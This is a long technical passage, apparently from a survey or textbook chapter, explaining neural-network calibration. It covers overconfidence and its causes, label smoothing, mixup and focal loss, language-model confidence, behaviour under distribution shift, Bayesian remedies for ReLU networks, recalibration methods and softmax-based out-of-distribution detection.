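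*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and Lucas, 2022) splits a network's calibration error on test data into its calibration error on the training data and the difference between the two. In the paper's experiments, calibration error on the training data was typically small, since a network that is right on all its training examples and nearly certain of each is well calibrated on them. The difference was never larger than the gap between test error and training error. The example above fits this pattern, with a gap in error of 10 percentage points and confidence at s = 5 that exceeds accuracy by 9.3. Carrell and colleagues infer that anything that narrows the gap in error, such as more data or a smaller model, should also improve calibration. But the gap in error is only an upper bound, so a network with a large gap can still be well calibrated, for instance after temperature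 scaling.

The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, also affects the margins. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with several optimizers. The recent optimizer Muon produced unusually large margins on the training data. Training ECE fell almost to zero, but the network was severely overconfident on test data. They also proved that ECE is at most (K − 1) times the average of exp(−m), where m is the true class's smallest margin over the other classes when the input changes slightly. As margins grow on correctly classified training data, this bound falls toward zero.

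The upper limit on ECE is of little use on test data, because each wrong prediction has a negative m and adds more than 1 to the sum. With ten classes, the limit exceeds 1, the highest possible ECE, as soon as more than one in nine predictions is wrong. In practice, though, a training loss that controls the margins improved test calibration with every optimizer, most of all with Muon, and did not reduce accuracy.

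### Overconfidence in simple models

Excess capacity can't be the whole explanation, since a model with few parameters and plenty of data can be overconfident too. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied logistic regression, which computes one logit as a weighted sum of the inputs. They assumed ideal conditions, in which a logistic model had generated the labels and there were many more examples than weights. They proved that, without regularization, the fitted model is still overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5. With n examples and d weights, the excess confidence is roughly proportional to d/n. The excess was clearly visible in a simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 weights.

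The overconfidence comes from estimation error. Weights fitted to a finite sample never point in exactly the right direction, so each logit contains some noise. Suppose the fitted model gives a group of inputs a logit of 2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.88. Their true logits will vary around a somewhat smaller value. If half of them are 0.8 and half are 2.8, the true probabilities are 0.69 and 0.94, and the average is only 0.82. Part of this drop occurs because the sigmoid function σ flattens toward the top, so decreasing a logit by one unit lowers the probability more than increasing it by one unit raises it.

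Whether the model is overconfident depends on the shape of σ. When Bai and colleagues replaced σ with another function they had constructed, and used a matching loss, the fitted model was underconfident at some confidence levels. Their overconfidence result also requires the number of weights to grow in proportion to the number of examples. If the number of weights stays fixed as the number of examples grows, the model is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident at a given confidence level.

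Calibration can both improve and worsen as a network gains parameters. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, analyzed a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer. They tuned the penalty on its weights and examined calibration as the number of parameters grew. The calibration curve resembled double descent, in which error falls, rises and falls again as a model gets larger. They also found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. A method that averages over many plausible sets of weights was well calibrated in their setting but made more classification errors.

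Minimizing the NLL can produce miscalibrated predictions, even though it is a proper loss, if the model can't represent the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which inputs of one class are spread evenly from −3 to 1, and inputs of the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 in the overlap and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps, and the curve with the lowest loss is badly calibrated. Always predicting 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher.

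Błasiok and colleagues then show that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its output lowers the expected loss. For example, if temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers the expected loss, the original network was miscalibrated. A calibrated model need not be accurate or have a loss close to the lowest possible.

Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version for gradual adjustments to the output. If no such adjustment can reduce the squared loss by more than 0.0001, then the calibration error, measured without bins, is at most 0.01. A deep network can learn many of these adjustments by itself, since a few extra layers can compute them. They therefore expect that, after thorough training, such adjustments would reduce the loss little further.

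Training minimizes the loss on the training data, whereas calibration on new inputs depends on the expected loss. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why some generations of networks are better calibrated than others. The image classifiers of 2017 fitted small datasets perfectly, so their training loss was a poor predictor of their test loss. When a model trains on a massive dataset, the two losses are nearly the same, so minimizing the training loss also minimizes the test loss. They present this as a heuristic explanation, not a theorem about real networks.

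### Training methods that lower confidence

Ordinary training labels give the true class a probability of 1, which a softmax can reach only with infinite logits. Label smoothing lowers this target to 1 − α + α/K and raises the target for every other class from 0 to α/K, where K is the number of classes and α is the smoothing parameter. For ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, and any larger gap increases the loss.

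Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared label smoothing with temperature scaling. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, label smoothing reduced ECE from 15.0% to 2.4%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 2.1%. For an ImageNet network, label smoothing reduced ECE from 7.1% to 3.5%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 2.2%, although Müller and colleagues had not tuned the smoothing factor α extensively for ImageNet. In a translation model, label smoothing improved both calibration and translation quality but made the NLL worse.

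Mixup blends the training examples themselves. It draws a number λ between 0 and 1 and combines two random images and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

With λ = 0.7, mixup blends an image of a cat with an image of a dog and labels the result "70% cat, 30% dog". Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found in *On Mixup Training* that networks trained this way were much better calibrated on several image and text datasets. To separate the effect of the blended images from that of the blended labels, they also trained networks on blended images that kept the full label of the nearer class. These networks did not show the same calibration benefit, so the soft labels must account for much of it. Stronger mixing made the networks underconfident.

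Focal loss leaves the labels alone and gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. If p is the probability given to the true class, the loss is

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

With γ = 3, the factor (1 − p)³ is 0.51 at p = 0.2 but only 0.001 at p = 0.9, so pushing an already confident, correct prediction closer to certainty barely lowers the loss. Mukhoti and colleagues compared networks trained with the different losses. The selected results below give the ECE before any correction, with the best temperature in parentheses. A temperature below 1 means the network was underconfident.

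| Network and data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.52% (2.1) | 7.81% (1.1) | 5.13% (1.1) |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.23% (2.2) | 4.26% (0.8) | 1.69% (0.9) |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 15.32% (1.4) | 15.23% (0.7) | 1.87% (1.0) |
| Tree-LSTM, film review sentiment | 7.37% (1.8) | 4.84% (1.2) | 16.05% (0.5) |

On Tiny ImageNet, label smoothing made an overconfident network underconfident but barely changed its ECE, so the change shows only in the fitted temperature. Focal loss gave very good calibration on Tiny ImageNet, but on film reviews it overcorrected badly and produced an underconfident network. It gave the lowest ECE in most of the tests, with about the same accuracy as cross-entropy.

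Minimizing focal loss does not generally yield the true class probabilities. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that focal loss is not strictly proper and that it can produce probabilities that are either too low or too high. For example, if one of two classes has a true probability of 0.9, the expected focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest when the network assigns that class a probability of about 0.65, so a network that minimized this loss perfectly would be badly underconfident. Focal loss improves calibration when this bias offsets the overconfidence caused by overfitting, and label smoothing and mixup rely on a similar balance.

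Methods that each reduce overconfidence can therefore cause underconfidence when combined. Averaging the probabilities of several networks (an ensemble) usually reduces overconfidence, and so does mixup. But *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports that using both consistently worsened calibration with three kinds of ensemble, because their effects added up to underconfidence. It proposes applying mixup only to classes on which the network is currently overconfident.

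### Newer image classifiers

By 2021, the best image classifiers no longer fitted the pattern of 2017. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families. On ImageNet, several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks. The best were the vision transformer (ViT) and the similar MLP-Mixer. ViT divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Neither family uses convolutions, the small sliding filters on which ResNets are built. Both kept their advantage after temperature scaling, so it did not come only from a better average level of confidence.

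Within most families, larger models had a higher ECE, as in the 2017 results, but they were also more accurate. The differences between families were more important. Changing a ResNet's size did not give it a ViT's combination of accuracy and calibration.

The amount of data used in pretraining, the training a model gets before it learns its final task, did not explain the differences either. Minderer and colleagues compared ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For one ResNet, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively. This counts against the idea that massive datasets produce calibration but doesn't refute it, because all these models were then trained further on ImageNet and temperature scaling had already removed any general overconfidence. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is a major factor, but they did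 not test this by changing the architecture alone.

They also warn that the number of bins can reverse a conclusion about how accuracy relates to calibration. After temperature scaling, their more accurate ResNets had a higher or lower ECE than the less accurate ones depending on the number of bins, because the noise in the estimate depends on accuracy. In a simulated system that could defer hard cases, a model with an error rate eight percentage points lower was a better choice than one with an ECE 0.9 points lower, as long as the system deferred no more than 70% of cases.

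The trend then seemed to reverse again. *Beyond Overconfidence* compares three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin transformer. On ImageNet, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated, and this time they were underconfident.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |

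A single temperature removed more than four-fifths of ConvNeXt's calibration error, so most of its underconfidence must have come from logits that were too small by a similar factor across inputs. After the correction, it was better calibrated than the ViT as well as more accurate. A high ECE before correction is therefore a poor reason to reject a model when held-out data are available. The initial underconfidence also affects these models' calibration on shifted images, where confidence tends to rise relative to accuracy.

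The study did not isolate the cause, but it lists architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization as candidates. Architecture alone seems an unlikely cause, because ConvNeXt is convolutional while BEiT and EVA are transformers. Pretraining on a large image collection can't be sufficient, since the ViT had it too. Soft labels are a plausible cause, because label smoothing and mixup both use them and tend to lower confidence, but the study did not retrain the models without them. Six models, with one version of each, are also too few to establish a trend for a whole generation.

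The ImageNet ranking did not hold for medical images. The same study fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. The two convolutional models were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets, regardless of generation. Minderer and colleagues' results on web images would suggest the opposite.

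The medical datasets ranged from 780 to about 109,000 images, and most had only a few classes. Corrections for miscalibration worked about as well on the skin images as on ImageNet but less well on the other three datasets. Temperature scaling and its ensemble version were the most reliable on the medical data, whereas isotonic regression and splines worked best on ImageNet. Someone building a diagnostic system should therefore measure calibration on that system's own data.

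### Language models

A language model is also a classifier that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the preceding text. Pretraining minimizes the NLL of the token that actually follows. Many models are trained on each piece of text only once during this stage, so they have little opportunity to memorize it, and training loss stays close to test loss. Błasiok and colleagues' argument implies that such models should be well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes earlier studies that did find pretrained models' next-token probabilities to be generally well calibrated. According to the same summary, later training on example answers and human preferences significantly degrades this calibration.

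Reinforcement learning has a different aim from pretraining. Suppose a model believes that answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and that it gives answer A with probability q. Under the NLL, the best q is 0.6. If training instead pays a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1, so the model should always answer A. That policy maximizes accuracy, but the probability the model assigns to A no longer indicates how likely A is to be correct.

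*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models became excessively confident in wrong answers when trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Earlier remedies added a calibration term to the reward, but the paper shows that the weight changes that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Its method trains reasoning and confidence separately. It matched the accuracy of a standard reinforcement learning method and had the best calibration of the methods tested.

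Confidence itself can mean several things in a language model. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared three versions on 80 models, using a set of difficult multiple-choice questions called MMLU-Pro:

- Token probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response.
- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes next to its answer when asked.
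- Hedging is the degree of doubt in the wording, such as "probably" or "might", as scored by a second language model.

Hedging did best on average, beating the runner-up by roughly 10% in both ECE and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. However, Tao and colleagues had checked the second model's scores only in a small experiment. The second model also tended to give high doubt to responses that ignored the instructions. Because such responses were often wrong, this made some small models look better at judging their own answers than they were.

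A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has an average token probability of 0.95, but the probability of that exact response is only about 0.6%. Neither number is the chance that the answer is correct, because a model can assign a high probability to every token in a fluent but mistaken argument.

This helps explain why studies seem to disagree about whether later training harms calibration. Tao and colleagues compared versions of the Qwen3 models before and after later training, and found that it improved both ECE and AUROC under all three measures and at every size. The earlier studies that found harm mostly examined the calibration of the model's token probabilities, whereas Tao and colleagues asked each model to reason, answer and express its doubt in a set format, and models without later training are poor at following such instructions. The comparison also covers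 only one family of models, so it doesn't show that preference training generally improves calibration.

Tao and colleagues found other differences from the image classifiers of 2017. Larger language models were usually better calibrated, although the gains leveled off, and the smallest Qwen3 models often did little better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. Models that reasoned at length before answering made over 20% fewer highly overconfident predictions. Higher accuracy did not always mean better calibration. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but was poorly calibrated, while a large Qwen3 model in reasoning mode was about 15 percentage points less accurate but had some of the most reliable confidence under all three measures.

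Work in 2026 has concentrated on teaching models to state their confidence more accurately. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that much of the problem arises when models trained to follow instructions judge their own answers too confidently. It proposes changing how people query the model, which requires no retraining.

Other researchers change the reward, but rewarding calibration alone can encourage wrong answers. Suppose a model outputs a confidence c with each answer and loses (1 − c)² points if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right, the smallest average loss it can get with that answer is 0.24 points, at c = 0.6. It would lose nothing by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Adding one point for every correct answer removes this incentive. An answer with a chance p of being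 right then scores p² on average when c = p, which is the highest average score for that answer, so the reward favors both better answers and accurate confidence.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out general conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration. It also describes rewards designed to favor overconfidence or underconfidence, and in its experiments the trained models tended to show the intended bias. The choice of reward therefore partly determines whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

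Even a sound reward can fail to calibrate a model that always states nearly the same confidence. A model that writes "95%" after every answer will rarely try 40% during training, so it can't learn that 40% would sometimes get a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle in current reasoning models. It proposes fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning to state a wide range of confidences, with targets derived from its own sampled answers. Across 16 benchmarks and several reinforcement learning methods, this improved both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

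## What happens to confidence when inputs differ from the training data

A network that is well calibrated on one distribution may not be well calibrated on another. In most tests, confidence becomes too high when the inputs change, because accuracy falls faster than confidence does. The exception is networks that start out underconfident, which the same change can bring closer to calibration. Far outside the range of the training data, a common type of network becomes almost certain of its answer. Temperature scaling on ordinary held-out data doesn't reliably solve these problems, and methods designed for shifted inputs rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

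### When every answer is wrong

If the cat-dog classifier receives only photographs of airplanes, its accuracy is 0, so its confidence would have to be 0 to be calibrated. But the largest of K softmax probabilities is always at least 1/K, so with two classes the classifier is overconfident by at least 50 percentage points, whatever its weights. With 1,000 classes, the minimum overconfidence is only 0.1 percentage points, although the actual overconfidence may be far higher.

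Adding inputs from new classes also makes a calibrated classifier overconfident. Suppose a classifier trained on cats and dogs assigns a confidence of 0.9 to its predictions for 100 cat and dog images and gets 90 right. If it assigns the same confidence to 25 airplane images, those predictions are all wrong, so only 90 of the 125 are correct, or 72%. Lowering the confidence from 0.9 to 0.72 would correct this only for that share of airplanes, which nobody knows in advance.

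The usual substitute goal is a uniform output, with probability 1/K for each of the K classes. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) derive this goal by treating each input as a draw from either a familiar or an unfamiliar distribution. Unfamiliar inputs normally have no relation to the classes, so there is no reason to favor any class.

Another possible target for the network's output on an unfamiliar input is the frequency of each class in the training data, which is the best guess it could make without seeing the input. This target matches a uniform output only when the classes are equally common. If 90% of the training photographs showed cats, it would give "cat" a confidence of 0.9, which would not warn anyone that the input was unfamiliar. A uniform output is a better warning, but the classifier may also produce one for a familiar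 animal that could be either a cat or a dog.

### Corrupted images, new text and changed ad data

Under covariate shift, a correct answer still exists, so calibration remains possible. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the first large comparison of methods under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. They also used rotated and shifted handwritten digits, newsgroup posts on topics absent from training, and Criteo, a set of 37 million records for predicting ad clicks. They replaced some of the Criteo entries with random ones to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time.

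Accuracy and the quality of the probabilities both declined as the shift grew, for every method. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset, with the upper quartile in parentheses. The dropout method averages many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off, and the ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

| Data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
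|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7% (28.8%) | 4.9% (18.0%) | 3.4% (17.4%) | 3.7% (11.0%) |
| ImageNet | 10.2% (16.4%) | 7.2% (12.9%) | 4.3% (10.9%) | 3.2% (5.3%) |
| Criteo | 9.7% (13.5%) | 11.3% (14.9%) | 8.5% (11.6%) | 10.0% (14.1%) |

Temperature scaling had mixed results under shift in this work, which people often cite as evidence that it fails. It still helped on the corrupted images, but much less than on ordinary test images, and ensembles did far better under severe corruption. On Criteo, temperature scaling made calibration worse than no correction. The ensemble had no advantage over the uncorrected network in ECE there either, though its Brier score was better.

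The ensemble's advantage on images did not come simply from having more weights. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, neither accuracy nor calibration improved under medium or strong shift. An ensemble of five networks was enough to get most of the benefit.

Ovadia and colleagues compared correction and training methods and concluded that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Minderer and colleagues compared architectures and found that the models best calibrated on ImageNet were also among the best calibrated on several shifted versions of it. Calibration declined more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer than in the other families. Larger models also kept their calibration better under shift, although they tended to be slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images. Ordinary test data can therefore help someone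 choose between architectures, but a low ECE after temperature scaling is weak evidence of good calibration on shifted inputs.

### Models that start out underconfident

The newer models in *Beyond Overconfidence* behave differently because they are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The study tested them on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, covering 19 types of corruption at five severities. It also used ImageNet-V2, which has 10,000 photographs collected later under the original procedure, and ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

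The older models became more overconfident as the corruption grew, while the ECE of the newer models fell even though their accuracy also fell. On ImageNet-V2, ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original photographs for the newer models and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones. On the much harder ImageNet-A, calibration deteriorated badly in the older models but stayed roughly stable in the newer ones.

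Distribution shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both older and newer models. The rise was smaller in the newer models, which is a real gain in robustness. The rise also partly canceled their initial underconfidence, but this was luck, since a slightly different shift could leave a model underconfident or make it overconfident.

Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence that served as a safety margin. It raised the ECE of EVA, one of the newer models, by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5, and even worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNet-V2. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A, while the older ResNet and ViT improved on both.

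The direction of the correction explains the difference. T is fitted on ID data and then fixed, so it stretches or compresses the logits of every later input by the same factor. For simplicity, the two-class example below assumes that all inputs in a row have the same confidence.

| Network and inputs | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
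| Overconfident, shifted | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Underconfident, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Underconfident, shifted | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

A T of about 1.34 lowers the overconfident network's confidence. This correction is too small for shifted inputs, but it still reduces the gap there from 22 points to 16. A T of about 0.63 raises the underconfident network's confidence. That network happened to be almost calibrated on shifted inputs, so the gap there grows from 2 points to 11. The Criteo result may have the same cause, because that network was trained for only one pass over its data and had little opportunity to become overconfident.

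The pattern did not extend to medical images. In models fine-tuned on photographs of skin lesions and tested on corrupted images, ECE rose with classification error for every architecture, including the newer ones. The study infers that the earlier robustness came mainly from pretraining on large amounts of similar data, not from the architectures themselves.

### Why scaling up an input drives confidence to 1

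Blurred photographs still resemble the training data. For inputs far from all of it, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general result. It concerns networks whose only nonlinear parts are the ReLU function, max(0, t), or similar operations such as max pooling. This includes standard ResNets but not transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear. The argument has four steps:

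1. Each ReLU is either off, with output 0, or on, with its input passed through unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is linear apart from a constant: f(x) = Vx + a. The input space therefore splits into a finite number of regions with flat sides, each with its own V and a.
2. Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The points αx lie on a straight ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one forever.
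3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. One class normally has the steepest slope vₖ · x, so its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax depends on these leads, and as they grow without limit the confidence approaches 1.

Suppose the logits in the last region are 0.5α + 1 for cat and 0.2α + 2 for dog. The cat logit minus the dog logit is then 0.3α − 1, so the confidence in cat is 0.88 at α = 10, 0.993 at α = 20, and above 0.9999 at α = 40.

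The theorem requires that V have no two identical rows in any region, because two classes with the same slope could stay tied. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. A few directions can still produce a tie, so the theorem covers "almost any" input rather than every input. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this rise in confidence. Dividing the logits by T also divides the largest logit's lead over the others by T, but T is fixed, so the lead still grows without limit. The softmax alone does not cause the rise. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples, so far from those examples all the logits approach 0 and the softmax output approaches a uniform distribution.

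### Bayesian layers and built-in densities

Training can push this overconfidence farther from the training data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give uniform outputs on noise images, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on such altered noise fell from 1.000 to 0.112, with no loss of accuracy. The theorem still applied after this training, since multiplying random noise images by a large enough factor still raised confidence to 99.9%. The median factor needed rose only from 8.1 to 45.3.

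A Bayesian last layer changes how confidence is computed. Ordinary training keeps one value for each weight. The Bayesian version keeps a bell-shaped distribution of plausible values for the final layer and averages the predictions over it. With two classes, let m be the average lead of one class and v its variance. The confidence is then approximately

σ(|m| / √(1 + πv/8))

When a network's weights have a probability distribution, scaling up the input by a factor α increases both the mean m of the output and its standard deviation √v in proportion to α. Their ratio settles at a finite value, so confidence stays below 1. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved this for two-class networks in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. One can add the distribution to a trained network without retraining it, and in the two-class approximation this does not change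 the predicted class.

A limit below 1 can still be high. If m = 0.3α and √v = 0.5α, confidence approaches 0.72, but with √v = 0.1α it approaches 0.99. The experiments produced both outcomes. On noise images scaled up by a factor of 2,000, a CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 98.7%, compared with 98.4% with temperature scaling and 17.4% with the Bayesian last layer. For a network trained on handwritten digits, average confidence was still 99.9% with the Bayesian last layer, and only a more elaborate treatment of all the layers reduced it to 55.6%. Noise was a favorable test for the Bayesian methods, because the experimenters had also used noise images to choose how widely the weights could vary.

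*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) removes the remaining overconfidence by adding a random function with mean zero, whose variance is negligible near the training data and grows with the cube of α. The denominator in the formula then grows as α^1.5 while the numerator grows only as α, so the ratio goes to zero and the output becomes uniform. The result holds for any number of classes, and the added function leaves the average logits unchanged.

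The remedy of Meinke and Hein builds two density models into the classifier, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar ones:

p(y|x) = [p(y|x, in) · p(x|in) + λ · p(x|out)/K] / [p(x|in) + λ · p(x|out)]

Here p(y|x, in) is the softmax output, and λ is how common unfamiliar inputs are relative to familiar ones. Suppose λ · p(x|out) is nine times p(x|in), and the softmax output for the predicted class is 0.99. With ten classes, the final confidence is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.19, and the ranking of the classes doesn't change.

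Both densities are mixtures of bell-shaped curves. If every curve in the unfamiliar model is wider than every curve in the familiar one, the familiar density falls faster with distance from the training data. Confidence then provably approaches 1/K, and the theorem gives a distance beyond which confidence is within a chosen margin of 1/K.

The formula also gives an upper limit on confidence throughout a region around a given input. Meinke and Hein searched such regions around noise images and found high-confidence inputs for every competing detection method on at least one dataset. Their method requires a second training set to represent unfamiliar inputs, and they used a large collection of tiny photographs. Such mixtures are crude models of images, so the guarantee is strongest for inputs such as noise and weakest for an unfamiliar animal that resembles a familiar one.

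### How much the theorem matters for photographs

Pixel values have a maximum, so images can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images. They also scaled up random noise until their CIFAR-10 network was nearly certain, then clipped the pixel values to the allowed range. The network still gave 99.9% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%. A network can therefore be highly confident about meaningless but valid images, though this doesn't show that such confidence is typical for the unfamiliar images it will meet.

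More natural changes tend to lower confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied eight image and text datasets with natural and artificial shifts. As the inputs became easier to tell apart from the training data, the networks' outputs moved toward the best blind guess described above, which is a uniform output for classifiers with balanced classes.

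They traced the effect to the later layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds constants called biases. Familiar inputs produce internal signals that line up with the weights. Unfamiliar inputs produce signals that line up less well, so they fade as they pass through the network. The output then depends mostly on the biases, and in the networks they examined, the biases alone produced predictions close to the class frequencies in the training data. They also found exceptions, including images altered to fool the network.

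The two findings are compatible. Multiplying an input by a large number amplifies a pattern the network already responds to, whereas a natural change tends to replace that pattern with one the network responds to less. For photographs, the second finding better describes average behavior, and the first, the theorem, shows a risk from extreme or hostile inputs. The theorem is more directly relevant in applications where measurements have no fixed maximum, such as those where a faulty sensor can report huge values.

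A network can become less confident on unfamiliar inputs and still become more overconfident, because its accuracy can fall further than its confidence. For example, if its confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.80 but its accuracy drops to 0.50, it is far more overconfident than before. The results of Kang and colleagues are therefore consistent with the rising calibration errors on corrupted images.

Kang and colleagues suggest choosing rewards so that a network's best decision without seeing the input is a safe one, such as abstaining. They train the network to predict the reward for each possible decision: 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, guessing a class blindly earns −3.5 on average, so abstaining is better. As inputs become less familiar, the network's predictions tend to favor abstaining more. The method does not need examples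 of unfamiliar inputs, but it depends on this tendency, which has known exceptions.

### Recalibrating for the new inputs

With enough labeled examples from the new distribution, one can refit the temperature. Recalibration is harder when only unlabeled inputs are available. Most methods for this case assume pure covariate shift, meaning that p(y|x) is unchanged.

Importance weighting makes the old held-out data stand in for the new data. It multiplies the loss on each labeled example by

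w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

and then fits the correction as usual. Suppose the held-out set has 900 photographs taken by day and 100 taken at night, but the proportions will be reversed in use. Each day photograph gets a weight of 1/9 and each night photograph a weight of 9. The 100 night photographs then carry 90% of the total weight, so a few unusual ones can distort the result. If the held-out set contains no night photographs at all, the ratio is infinite and the method fails. In practice one must also estimate the ratio, which is difficult for images.

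*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes four such methods from 2020 to 2023 and a 2024 alternative, PseudoCal, which uses mixup to blend new inputs into artificial examples and then calibrates on those. PseudoCal needs no density ratio, but it works only to the extent that errors on the artificial examples resemble errors on the real inputs.

Dong and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which a classifier stays calibrated after a covariate shift. Among inputs with the same output probabilities, the average true probability of each class must be the same in the old and new distributions. The earlier classifier was more accurate by day than at night at the same confidence, so a change in the mix of day and night photographs would violate this condition and harm its calibration. If it were equally accurate by day and at night at each confidence level,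 the mix could change without harm. This condition is much weaker than requiring the two input distributions to match, which is what importance weighting tries to achieve.

Their method adds a term for this condition to the training loss. It sorts old and new inputs into bins by the classifier's output, compares the average class probabilities in matching bins, and penalizes the difference. The true probabilities are unknown, so a second output layer, trained on the old labels, estimates them for both sets. Dong and colleagues report that the method is effective on simulated and real shifts. Its weakness is that the second layer shares most of its network with the classifier. If both are overconfident on night photographs, the averages may match even though the real accuracy differs between old and new inputs.

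If accuracy on the new inputs could be estimated without labels, one could choose T so that average confidence on them equals the estimate, as Clarté and colleagues did with known accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods that predict a model's performance on unlabeled shifted data, several of which use the model's confidence. The benchmark has 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the methods ranked performance well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, such as a change of camera location or background. A recalibration method that does well on blurred or noisy images may therefore fail on the shifts that matter in use.

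## Detection scores computed from a classifier's logits

Many detectors leave a trained classifier unchanged and compute a score from its logits. The oldest score is the classifier's confidence, which detects unfamiliar inputs better than one would expect from its poor calibration on them. Later scores use a softmax temperature far above any value that would calibrate the network, or skip the softmax and use the logits directly. They usually work better than confidence, but the gains are small when the unfamiliar images resemble the training classes, and on some networks confidence works better.

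### Maximum softmax probability

When researchers use confidence as a detection score, they call it the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on image and text classifiers, including a tagger that labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. The table gives some of their results.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
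|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
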